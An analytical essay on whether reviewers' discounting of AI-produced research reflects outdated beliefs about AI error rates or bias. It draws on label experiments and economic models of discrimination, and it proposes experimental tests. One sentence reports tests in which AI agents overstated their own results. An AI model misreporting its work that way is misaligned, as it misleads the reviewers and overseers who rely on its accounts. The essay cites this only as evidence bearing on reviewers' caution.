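Labels can also change how people rank finished work. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), raters judged articles that people had written alone, with AI editing, or with AI generating some of the content. In one set of results, articles with AI-generated content made up 63.6% of the top tenth when raters didn't know about the AI and 24.5% when they did. The share of AI-edited articles rose from 24.3% to 45.4%. Like the AI reviewers, the raters penalized work that AI had produced but not work it had helped with.

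*LLM or Human?* is sometimes cited as finding no such penalty for scientific abstracts. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate abstracts written by people, by a language model, or by people and then edited by the model. Some participants knew how each abstract had been produced, and the rest had to guess. The figures are average trust ratings on a scale from −2 to +2.

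| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 | +0.55 |

Disclosing authorship didn't lower trust in the AI-written abstracts, but it greatly increased trust in the other two kinds. AI-written abstracts had the highest average trust when readers were guessing who wrote them and the lowest when they knew. At a conference that ranks papers against each other, an AI-written paper would be at a disadvantage even though its own score didn't fall. With so few participants, the differences could be partly due to chance.

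The readers who had to guess the type of abstract were right in 35 of 98 cases, hardly more than the third expected by chance, and recognised only three of the 33 AI-written abstracts. A reviewer who marks papers down on suspicion of AI use will often penalise the wrong ones.

The choice of comparison matters in other studies too. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how labels affect people's judgement of fallacies in comments. Participants' average trust rating was 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.93 for those labelled as AI and 2.83 for those with no label. The AI label therefore carried a penalty of about three quarters of a point compared with the human label, but no penalty compared with no label.

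In *Know Your Author* (2026), an AI label on identical short stories made no reliable difference to average ratings, but readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the labeled stories. Readers with a better opinion of AI penalized them little or not at all. The label may have been easy to miss, since 14% of participants couldn't recall it. A referee probably reads a required AI-use section more carefully than participants read the label, because the paper's acceptance depends on the review.

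Only one of these studies collected accept-or-reject decisions on scientific writing, and its reviewers saw no AI labels. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), 297 people edited abstracts of computer science papers. Some started from the original abstract and others from one written by GPT-4o, and half of each group knew the source. The 159 reviewers accepted between 71% and 77% of the edited abstracts in each of the four groups, with no significant differences.

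This result shows that AI-written abstracts can do as well as human ones under blind review, at least after a person has edited them. It doesn't show what the same reviewers would have decided if they had known which abstracts were AI-written, and it concerns only the wording of the abstracts, because Hazra and colleagues took the underlying research from published papers.

### Why a label gap doesn't reveal its cause

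Even a perfect label experiment would measure only the size of a discount. Suppose a reviewer would give a paper $s$ points if it were certainly sound and $f$ points if it were certainly flawed. After reading, the reviewer thinks it is sound with probability $p_H$ if the label names a human author, and $p_{AI}$ if it names AI. If the reviewer also takes off $b$ points out of bias, the gap between the two ratings is

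$$\text{gap} = (s - f)(p_H - p_{AI}) + b$$

Let a sound paper be worth 8 points and a flawed one 3. These three reviewers, invented for illustration, all show a gap of exactly one point:

- One knows that AI papers of this kind are currently 20 percentage points less likely to be sound, and so takes off 5 × 0.2 = 1 point.
- Another believes the same, but the difference has disappeared since the reviewer last looked.
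- The last knows there is no difference and takes off a point anyway.

The experiment measures the left side of the equation but not the reviewer's beliefs or bias. Even if it also measured the beliefs, telling the first reviewer from the second would require the current error rate. A gap of zero wouldn't rule out bias, because a biased reviewer might believe that AI papers are more reliable than human ones, and the two effects could cancel out.

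Leysen and colleagues call the penalty a bias, arguing that their AI reviewers doubted the experiments without checking any code or data. But a reviewer who can't check an experiment has to rely partly on what is known about similar ones. If experiments run by agents more often have flaws that don't show in the paper, the agent statement is evidence, and a somewhat lower rating is reasonable. Epoch AI's October tests, in which agents overstated their own results, suggest that part of the penalty may be warranted, though the ratings alone aren't enough to determine how much.

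Schilke and Reimann found that the loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who considered AI accurate and viewed technology favourably. Beliefs about errors therefore seem to explain some of the loss, and something else, such as a feeling that using AI isn't legitimate, may explain the rest. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary people's beliefs about AI's accuracy, and those who consider it accurate may differ from others in many ways.

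The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of posts about science and health. An AI label lowered the ratings of true posts but often raised those of false ones. If readers had simply assumed that AI makes more mistakes, the label should have lowered both. Readers may instead expect AI to write true and false claims equally well, and so give less weight to how convincing a post sounds.

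### What nobody has measured over time

Researchers could test whether discounts go out of date by repeating the same label experiment as AI improves, or by varying the model version named in the label. No published study appears to have done either with human reviewers. Bo and colleagues repeated one design after a year and a half, but their judges were AI models, and they used different models the second time. Their result shows how judgments differ between model generations, but not how any one judge's judgments change over time.

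Leysen and colleagues varied the brand of the agent but not its version. Jev's probability-weighted rating fell by 0.73 points when the statement named ChatGPT, and by a little over 0.3 when it named Claude or Gemini. Leysen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Saraf and others in which AI judges scored a text higher if it was labelled as Claude's and lower if it was labelled as Gemini's, whichever model had written it. Names therefore affect AI judges' scores, but a label without a version can't show whether a reviewer gives newer models more credit, because "ChatGPT" could mean a model from 2023 or one from last month.

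Comparing label studies from different years doesn't show whether reviewers' discounts have changed over time. The 2024 study of AI writing used articles by crowd workers, and the 2026 study of abstracts used machine-learning experts and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A smaller penalty in the later study could come from differences in the readers, the task, the label or the quality of the text.

The comparison group can also change, because readers may start to suspect AI in unlabelled work as AI writing becomes more common. The gap between work labelled "AI" and unlabelled work would then shrink even if nobody thought better of AI. A repeated experiment would need a group that knows a person did the work, and such work is becoming scarce. None of the AI-use statements in the sample of ICLR 2027 submissions reported using no AI.

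Schilke and Reimann write, in an account published by the University of Arizona, that it is unclear whether the trust penalty will fade as AI becomes more reliable. The same is true of reviewers' discounts. The error rate of the best systems on short proofs fell sharply during 2026, but no experiment shows whether referees' discounts on such proofs changed too. Without that evidence, the size of a label penalty measured today can't show whether reviewers' views of AI reliability are out of date.

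## How to tell an outdated belief from a bias

A label experiment can measure a discount, but it can't show whether an outdated belief or a bias caused it, because either would produce the same data. Economists call this an identification problem, and they face it when they ask why an employer treats two groups differently.

### Four reviewers who make the same decisions

Bohren and colleagues set out the problem with a model of hiring that applies to refereeing with little change. A reviewer reads a paper and forms an impression $s$ of its quality. Because reading is fallible, the reviewer's final estimate also depends on $\mu$, the average quality they expect of such papers. If the reading gets a weight of $w$, the estimate is $ws + (1-w)\mu$. The reviewer accepts the paper if the estimate reaches a bar $u$, so the impression has to be at least

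$$s^* = \frac{u - (1-w)\mu}{w}$$

Suppose a reviewer expects human papers to average 5 on some quality scale, gives that expectation 20% of the weight and their reading of the paper 80%, and requires a combined score of 6. A human paper then needs a score of 6.25 from the reading. These four reviewers all treat human papers this way but require 6.75 from an AI paper.

| Reviewer's view of AI papers | Expected average | Weight on the reading | Bar | Impression needed |
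|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are worse | 3 | 80% | 6 | 6.75 |
| They should meet a higher standard | 5 | 80% | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| A little of both | 4.5 | 80% | 6.3 | 6.75 |
| Their flaws are harder to see | 5 | 57% | 6 | 6.75 |

The four would make the same decision on every paper. Any combination of a low opinion of AI papers and a high bar fits the data if the two add up to 6.75.

An analyst who knows the true quality of AI papers can still mistake a reviewer's false belief for a bias. Suppose AI papers average 4.5, and the analyst assumes that reviewers know this. The analyst will conclude that all four reviewers set the bar at 6.3 for AI and 6 for people. But the reviewer who expects AI papers to average 3 uses the same bar for both.

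Economists have often risked making this mistake. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. In 49 of them, researchers formally tested whether dislike or beliefs explained the unequal treatment. They tested the accuracy of the beliefs in only seven.

### An experiment that measured beliefs

Bohren and colleagues then ran a hiring experiment to show how much this omission can matter. They recruited 589 workers in the United States and India, who each answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers, which gave age, gender, country and details such as a favourite film, but no scores. The employer stated the highest wage they would pay each worker, knowing that a hired worker would earn them one cent per correct answer. Employers also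 guessed the average score of each group.

| Comparison | Gap in wages offered, in cents | Gap in actual scores | Gap in believed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans compared with Indians | −2.14 | +0.65 | −2.72 |
| Men compared with women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |

Employers offered Americans 2.14 cents less than Indians, although the Americans had scored slightly higher. Employers thought the Americans had scored 2.72 points lower, which is more than enough to explain the lower offers. An analyst who compared only wages and actual scores would infer a dislike of Americans. The same analyst would infer that employers favoured women over men by 2.27 cents, but the gap falls to 0.84 cents after accounting for what employers believed about the scores.

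Employers might invent a belief to justify an offer they had already made. To check this, Bohren and colleagues promised half the employers a large reward for accurate guesses, and their guesses were nearly the same as those of the other half.

The researchers then told employers the true averages and showed them ten more profiles. The Indian workers' advantage fell by half, or by about four-fifths in an analysis that compared each employer's later offers with their earlier ones. The gap between men and women grew by 0.64 cents, though this could be due to chance. Employers had underestimated that gap, so accurate information gave them a reason to widen it. Similarly, reviewers who think AI makes fewer errors than it does should mark AI work down more once they know the true rate.

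Part of the Indian advantage remained after employers received the information. Their own guesses had already accounted for the whole gap, so the remainder is more likely to come from employers who only partly believed the new figures, or didn't fully use them, than from dislike of Americans. Bohren and colleagues can't confirm this because they did not ask for beliefs a second time. An analyst who saw only the offers before and after the information could easily overestimate bias by attributing the remainder to dislike of Americans.

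### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The arithmetic works for any two groups, but AI papers differ from groups of people in ways that affect both the tests and how to interpret their results.

Judging a person by their group's average is unfair to that person even if the average is right. Using accurate information about how somebody produced a paper is ordinary caution, like asking which instrument a laboratory used. An accurate belief about AI's reliability therefore does more to justify trusting AI work less than an accurate belief about a group does to justify discriminating against its members. However, a careful author can still suffer for other people's careless use of AI.

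A referee may also hold AI papers to a higher bar without disliking AI, either because they want a person to answer for any mistakes or because they want to reserve credit for people. Neither reason has any bearing on whether a result is sound, so a study of bias should ask reviewers how likely the result is to be correct and, separately, whether they would publish it.

Whether a paper counts as AI work depends partly on the author's honesty. Leysen and colleagues read 160 AI-use statements from conference submissions and found that 24 disclosed work by agents. They also cite evidence that researchers use AI more than they declare. Papers labelled "AI" may therefore come from unusually candid authors, whose error rate could differ from that of all authors who used an agent.

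The average quality of AI work can also change within months, so researchers have to measure beliefs and error rates at the same time. If they compared a February survey of reviewers' beliefs with error rates from October, even reviewers who were right in February could look out of date. But researchers can get a new error rate whenever they need one by giving the current model new problems.

Competition probably restrains biased reviewers less than biased employers. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection to explaining discrimination by employers' dislike of a group, which is that employers who turn away good workers should lose business to employers who don't. A referee usually loses nothing by rejecting a sound AI-generated paper.

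### What each test predicts

| Test | If the belief is outdated | If the reviewer is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the believed error rate | Too high now, but right for earlier models | Accurate |
| Give the current error rate | The discount shrinks to the warranted part | The discount hardly changes |
| Vary the stated model version | The reviewer gives newer versions too little extra credit | The reviewer credits the improvement but marks every version down |
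| Compare the later success of accepted work | Borderline AI papers do better than human ones | Borderline AI papers do better than human ones |
| Follow the discount over time | It falls once reviewers see new results | It stays after they have seen them |
| Make the work easier to check | It shrinks | It stays |

These are predictions for pure cases. A reviewer with both an outdated belief and a bias would fall somewhere in between.

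### Asking for the believed error rate

The simplest test is to ask referees what share of AI results they expect to be wrong. The question must specify the kind of work, because a referee may have different expectations for proofs and for experiments. It must also specify whether to count all attempts or only published results. For OpenAI's October mathematics papers, a referee who said that AI fails nine times in ten would be roughly right about the attempts but far too pessimistic about the published papers.

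If a reviewer's estimate of AI's error rate is outdated, it should be too high now but accurate for the time when the reviewer formed it. In February 2026, the best public models got eight of First Proof's ten problems wrong. A referee who last looked at AI proofs that month and still expects an 80% error rate from the best systems very probably has an outdated belief. If the referee had read October's results and still said 80%, lack of evidence couldn't explain the estimate.

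Researchers should also ask how often referees expect human papers to be wrong, since the discount depends on the difference between the two expected error rates. A referee who expects 40% of AI papers and 40% of human papers to be wrong may be too harsh on both, but that belief gives no reason to mark AI papers down relative to human ones.

### Giving the current rate and splitting the gap

An experiment that tells some reviewers the current error rate can show how much of their discount on AI papers comes from an outdated belief rather than bias. Suppose researchers randomly assign reviewers to three groups, and everyone reads the same AI papers and estimates the probability that each is sound.

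| Who judges | Mean judged soundness |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who don't know that AI wrote the papers | 0.70 |
| Reviewers who know | 0.40 |
| Reviewers who know, and have also seen the current error rate | 0.60 |
| A calibrated reader who knows | 0.65 |

The calibrated reader is a benchmark, not a group in the experiment. Of the papers such a reader gives a 65% chance of being sound, 65% are sound. Researchers can therefore estimate the benchmark by checking the papers thoroughly.

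The gap between blind and labelled judgements is 0.30. It divides as follows:

$$\underbrace{0.70-0.40}_{\text{whole discount}} = \underbrace{(0.60-0.40)}_{\text{outdated belief}} + \underbrace{(0.65-0.60)}_{\text{remaining bias}} + \underbrace{(0.70-0.65)}_{\text{warranted discount}}$$

Of the total discount of 0.30, the outdated belief accounts for 0.20, bias for 0.05, and the remaining 0.05 is warranted. Two-thirds of the discount would disappear if reviewers knew the current rate. Hiding the label would remove all of it, including the warranted part.

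We call the 0.20 an outdated belief because we assumed that the reviewers' old error rate was once correct. The experiment alone would show only that the belief was mistaken. To show that it was outdated, researchers would also have to compare the reviewers' stated error rates with the record of earlier models.

The smaller parts are hard to measure. Suppose each reviewer judges one paper and the judgements have a standard deviation of 0.25. About 25 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of 0.20. Detecting a bias of 0.05 would take nearly 200 informed reviewers, even if the researchers knew the benchmark exactly. Estimating the benchmark to within five points would take thorough checks of about 350 papers. A small study could therefore show that an outdated belief matters, but its estimate of bias would be very imprecise.

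The remaining 0.05 may also reflect strictness toward all papers, in which case well-informed reviewers would rate human papers 0.05 below their true soundness too. The study needs human papers of known soundness to rule this out.

### When reviewers don't trust the figure

The calculation assumes that reviewers believe the error rate they receive. If they don't, part of their outdated belief remains and the calculation counts it as bias.

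In the example, the information raised judged soundness by 0.20. If reviewers moved only 80% as far as they would have if they had fully trusted the figure, full trust would have raised judged soundness by 0.20 / 0.8, or 0.25, to 0.65, which matches the calibrated reader's judgement. The 0.05 gap that looked like bias would then have come from distrust of the figure.

A referee may reasonably suspect an AI company of choosing flattering test problems, or doubt that a rate measured on one set of papers applies to another. A referee may also overlook or forget a figure from a trusted source, which would have the same effect on the calculation as distrusting it.

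Researchers can measure the distrust by telling reviewers the correct error rate and then asking again what they believe it is. They can then analyze the reviewers who now give the correct rate separately. This group may be less biased than the rest, because people who dislike AI may be more likely to reject good news about it. The discount in this group is therefore likely to understate the average bias, while the discount among all reviewers who were told the rate is likely to overstate it.

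A better remedy is to let reviewers check a random sample themselves. A referee who has found eight of ten AI proofs sound has less reason to distrust the source of the figure. This takes longer, but if the referee still discounts AI-generated work afterwards, that is stronger evidence of bias.

Reviewers may also raise their ratings because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find, which would make bias look smaller than it is. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their experiment, though they think the effect is probably small. Paying reviewers for accurate judgements would give them a reason to report what they think.

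### Changing the model version

Another test is to tell some reviewers that a proof came from an older model and others that it came from a newer one. The label should include the model's release date, because many reviewers won't know which version is newer.

Comparing reviewers' judgments of two model versions cancels out any constant bias for or against AI. Suppose reviewers judge a proof 35% likely to be sound when the label names the old model and 40% likely when it names the new one. If calibrated readers would raise their estimate by 25 percentage points instead of five, the reviewers have greatly underestimated the improvement.

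Suppose reviewers rate the new model 25 points higher than the old one, but rate both 10 points lower than calibrated readers would. Their beliefs about the improvement are accurate. The constant penalty looks like a bias, but it may also come from underestimating the reliability of both models. Asking reviewers to estimate each model's error rate would help distinguish these explanations.

A reviewer who gives both versions the same rating may not know that the new model is better, or may know but not care. Researchers can tell these cases apart by adding each version's error rate to the label for half the reviewers. Those who only had an outdated belief should then rate the versions differently.

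Researchers who attribute the same proof to two different models have to mislead some reviewers and tell them afterwards. To avoid this, they could have both models solve the same problem and use two proofs that blind referees rated equally. Comparing versions from one company is also safer, since a reviewer may prefer one company to another.

### Comparing how accepted papers turn out

If reviewers demand too much of AI papers, the ones they accept should be sound more often than comparable human papers. Economists call this comparison an outcomes-based test and have used it to study lending, policing and bail decisions. A lender who sets a higher bar for one group should see fewer defaults among that group's borderline loans.

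This test can show that a discount is too large, but not why. A reviewer who wrongly expects most AI papers to be flawed will accept only the strongest, and so will a reviewer who knows the error rate but dislikes AI. Bohren and colleagues show that the test can at most rule out a reviewer who has accurate beliefs and applies the same bar to all papers.

Comparing how often accepted papers are sound, on average, can mislead even about whether the discount on AI papers is too large. Suppose a fair reviewer accepts any paper with at least a 50% chance of being sound. Half of the AI papers come with a computer-checked proof and have a 95% chance, and the other half have a 20% chance. Half of the human papers have an 80% chance and half have a 55% chance. The reviewer accepts all the human papers but only the AI papers with checked proofs. On average, 95% of the accepted AI papers and 67.5% of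 the accepted human papers are sound, even though the reviewer applied the same threshold to both. The fair comparison is between AI and human papers that barely met the threshold.

Authors who use AI may also check their papers more carefully before submitting them if they expect a hostile referee. Accepted AI papers would then do well partly because reviewers discount them, and researchers could mistake the effect of this extra care for the ordinary quality of AI work.

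### Following the discount over time

A single measurement can't show whether reviewers respond to a better record. In *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) tested for this response on a mathematics forum where users' votes on each other's posts add up to a public reputation score.

The researchers wrote 280 original mathematics questions and posted each from its own account. Half the accounts were new. Research assistants had built up the reputations of the other half to the top quarter on the forum. The researchers then randomly reassigned male and female usernames to these established accounts, so that scores under male and female names reflected equally good earlier posts. They also posted answers to other people's questions from a separate set of new accounts. After a week, they counted the reputation points each post had earned.

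| Type of post | Average points under a male name | Average points under a female name |
|---|---|---|
| Question from a new account | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Question from an established account | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Answer from a new account | 3.2 | 4.6 |

On new accounts, questions under women's names earned less. On established accounts, they earned more. (The difference for answers could be due to chance.)

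If voters had simply disliked women, they would also have discriminated against women with established accounts. If all voters had shared correct beliefs about men's and women's ability, a good record would have narrowed the gap without reversing it. In the model, a reversal can happen if some voters wrongly expect less of women and others know this. Those others infer that a woman must have posted better questions than a man to earn the same score, so they give her more credit.

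Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg therefore attribute the early gap to "biased beliefs", by which they mean incorrect ones. The experiment can't show whether those beliefs had ever been accurate, so it doesn't distinguish an outdated belief from a stereotype that was always false.

A similar study of AI could follow referees as a named system builds a record of sound papers. If the discount shrinks as the record grows, it came at least partly from beliefs. A reversal, with referees favouring the AI system over a person with the same record, would be harder to interpret than it was on the forum. Referees might think the AI faced tougher reviewers, or they might correctly believe that it has improved since earning the record. An updated model may also carry the same name as the one that earned the record.

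Reviewers who reject AI papers unread don't see the record improve, so a discount that never shrinks isn't proof of bias. The kind of news that reaches them also matters. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which early discrimination corrects itself if employers learn about workers mainly from successes. If they learn mainly from failures, workers who start out almost equal can end up with very different careers. A journal editor who hears about AI papers only when somebody finds a mistake is in the second situation.

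Researchers could deal with this by repeating the three-group experiment every six months and giving the informed group the latest error rate each time. If the discount falls in the informed group but not in the others, reviewers aren't learning the new error rates on their own. If the discount stays too large even among reviewers who state the correct rate, the explanation is probably bias.

### Making the work easier to check

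The forum experiment also included a test that doesn't require waiting. Voters judge an answer mainly by whether it is correct, but a question by whether it is interesting or useful, which is more subjective. If voters expect less of women, this should affect answers less than questions, because voters can see whether an answer is right. Dislike of women should lower the votes for both. On new accounts, women's questions did worse than men's but their answers did not, which again suggests that beliefs, rather than dislike, were responsible.

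The four invented reviewers show why this works. Suppose each has five equally informative, independent readings of every paper instead of one. The required impression for a human paper falls to 6.05. The reviewer who expects AI papers to be worse requires 6.15 for an AI paper, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. The reviewer with the higher bar requires 6.47, so the gap shrinks only to 0.42. With enough evidence, a reviewer's prior expectations hardly affect the decision, but a higher bar still does.

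The extra evidence has to be of the same kind, such as five similar referee reports. Adding the program's code to a referee report might not work, because a reviewer could think that code reveals more about AI work than about human work. The test also doesn't distinguish an outdated belief from an accurate one, since both lose influence as the evidence improves.

Antoniou included this test in the study of economics answers labelled as human or AI. The 349 participants, all in Britain, got either questions with a clear mathematical answer or questions that needed more judgement. They earned £0.50 each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

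The study found no significant difference between the human and AI labels for either kind of question, so there was no discount to explain. A belief that AI is less able and a preference for AI could have cancelled each other out, though Antoniou found no sign of this. For the mathematical questions, the study treated any difference below 1.5 on a scale from −5 to 5 as negligible, so it could have missed a modest discount.

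### Beliefs that resist good news

A belief can be outdated because of a bias. A referee who dislikes AI may accept every report of an invented reference and find fault with every report of a correct proof. The referee's belief about AI may have been accurate in 2024, but it now persists because of that dislike rather than a lack of information.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) summarises a long line of research in which people interpret new information in ways that favour what they already think. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

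Reacting more strongly to failures than to successes can be correct. Suppose a reviewer is unsure whether an AI system errs 5% or 20% of the time. A wrong result is four times as likely at the higher rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. A sound result is only 1.19 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one (95% against 80%), so it takes about eight sound results to offset one wrong one.

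People seem to adjust to how informative an outcome is. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with AI systems that stated how confident they were. When the AI was overconfident, participants' learning rate for basic trust, estimated with a fitted model, was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. A higher rate means a single outcome changes trust more. In another condition, the rates were 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. An unequal reaction is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the two outcomes are equally informative.

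A fair test would make good and bad news equally informative. Suppose reviewers think an AI system's error rate is either 20% or 80% and consider the two equally likely. The researchers check one randomly chosen result and tell the reviewers whether it was sound. A sound result should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 80%, and a wrong one should reduce it to 20%. If reviewers go down to 20% after bad news but only up to 60% after good news, they have given the good news too little weight.

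The researchers should repeat the test with results from human authors. Reviewers who also revise their beliefs too little after good news about people are generally hard to impress. If reviewers resist good news only about AI, their outdated belief comes at least partly from a bias. In that case, giving them the current error rate again probably won't help, and blind review would work better.

### Separating disbelief from caution

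A reviewer can believe that an AI finding is probably right and still have good reason to reject it. Let $C$ be the cost of accepting a flawed result, $M$ the cost of missing a sound one, and $p$ the chance that the result is sound. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and rejecting has an expected cost of $pM$. Accepting is better when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

If accepting a flawed result is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the threshold for accepting a result is a 50% probability that it is sound. If accepting a flawed result is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

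In safety research, it may be reasonable to treat accepting a flawed finding as nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, because a false finding could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 AI safety findings and knows that each has an 85% chance of being sound. If rejecting one sound finding counts as 1 unit of harm, accepting all 100 would let in about 15 flawed findings and do 15 × 9 = 135 units of harm. Rejecting all 100 would lose about 85 sound findings and do 85 units of harm. The reviewer should therefore reject them all, even though most are sound.

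If human findings have a 92% chance of being sound, the same reviewer should accept all of them. This reviewer has accurate beliefs and applies the same bar to human and AI findings, but an observer who sees every human finding accepted and every AI one rejected might well suspect prejudice.

The high bar for important findings also makes outdated beliefs more harmful. If the share of AI findings that are sound rises to 92% and the reviewer still thinks it is 85%, this seven-point error leads the reviewer to reject all of them, including the 92 in every 100 that are sound. Reviewers therefore need more precise error rates for important findings than for routine work.

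A reviewer can check a finding thoroughly before deciding whether to accept it. Suppose the finding has probability $p$ of being sound, rejecting a sound finding does harm $M$, and accepting an unsound one does harm $C$. Without a check, the expected harm is $pM$ from rejecting and $(1-p)C$ from accepting. If a check always gives the right answer and takes effort $K$, measured on the same scale as the harms, it is the best choice whenever $K$ is less than both. With $p = 0.85$, $M = 1$ and $C = 9$, the expected harms are 0.85 and 1.35, so checking is best whenever $K$ is below 0.85.

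The bar could reasonably be higher for AI work if its mistakes did more damage. Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, found that consumers expect AI to make fewer errors than people but to be more likely to make a severe one. A reviewer who thinks AI's mistakes do twice as much damage as human ones would raise the bar from 90% to 18/19, or about 95%. That view may be right, or it may be outdated, as a belief about the error rate can be, so researchers should ask about the severity of errors as well as their number.

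To separate caution from disbelief, researchers can ask each reviewer how likely each paper's findings are to be correct and whether they would accept the paper. The lowest probability at which a reviewer accepts a paper is that reviewer's threshold. Suppose it is 90% for human findings and 95% for AI findings. If a mistake in either would do the same harm and nothing else about the work justifies a stricter standard, the extra five points are a bias, even if the reviewer's probabilities are accurate.
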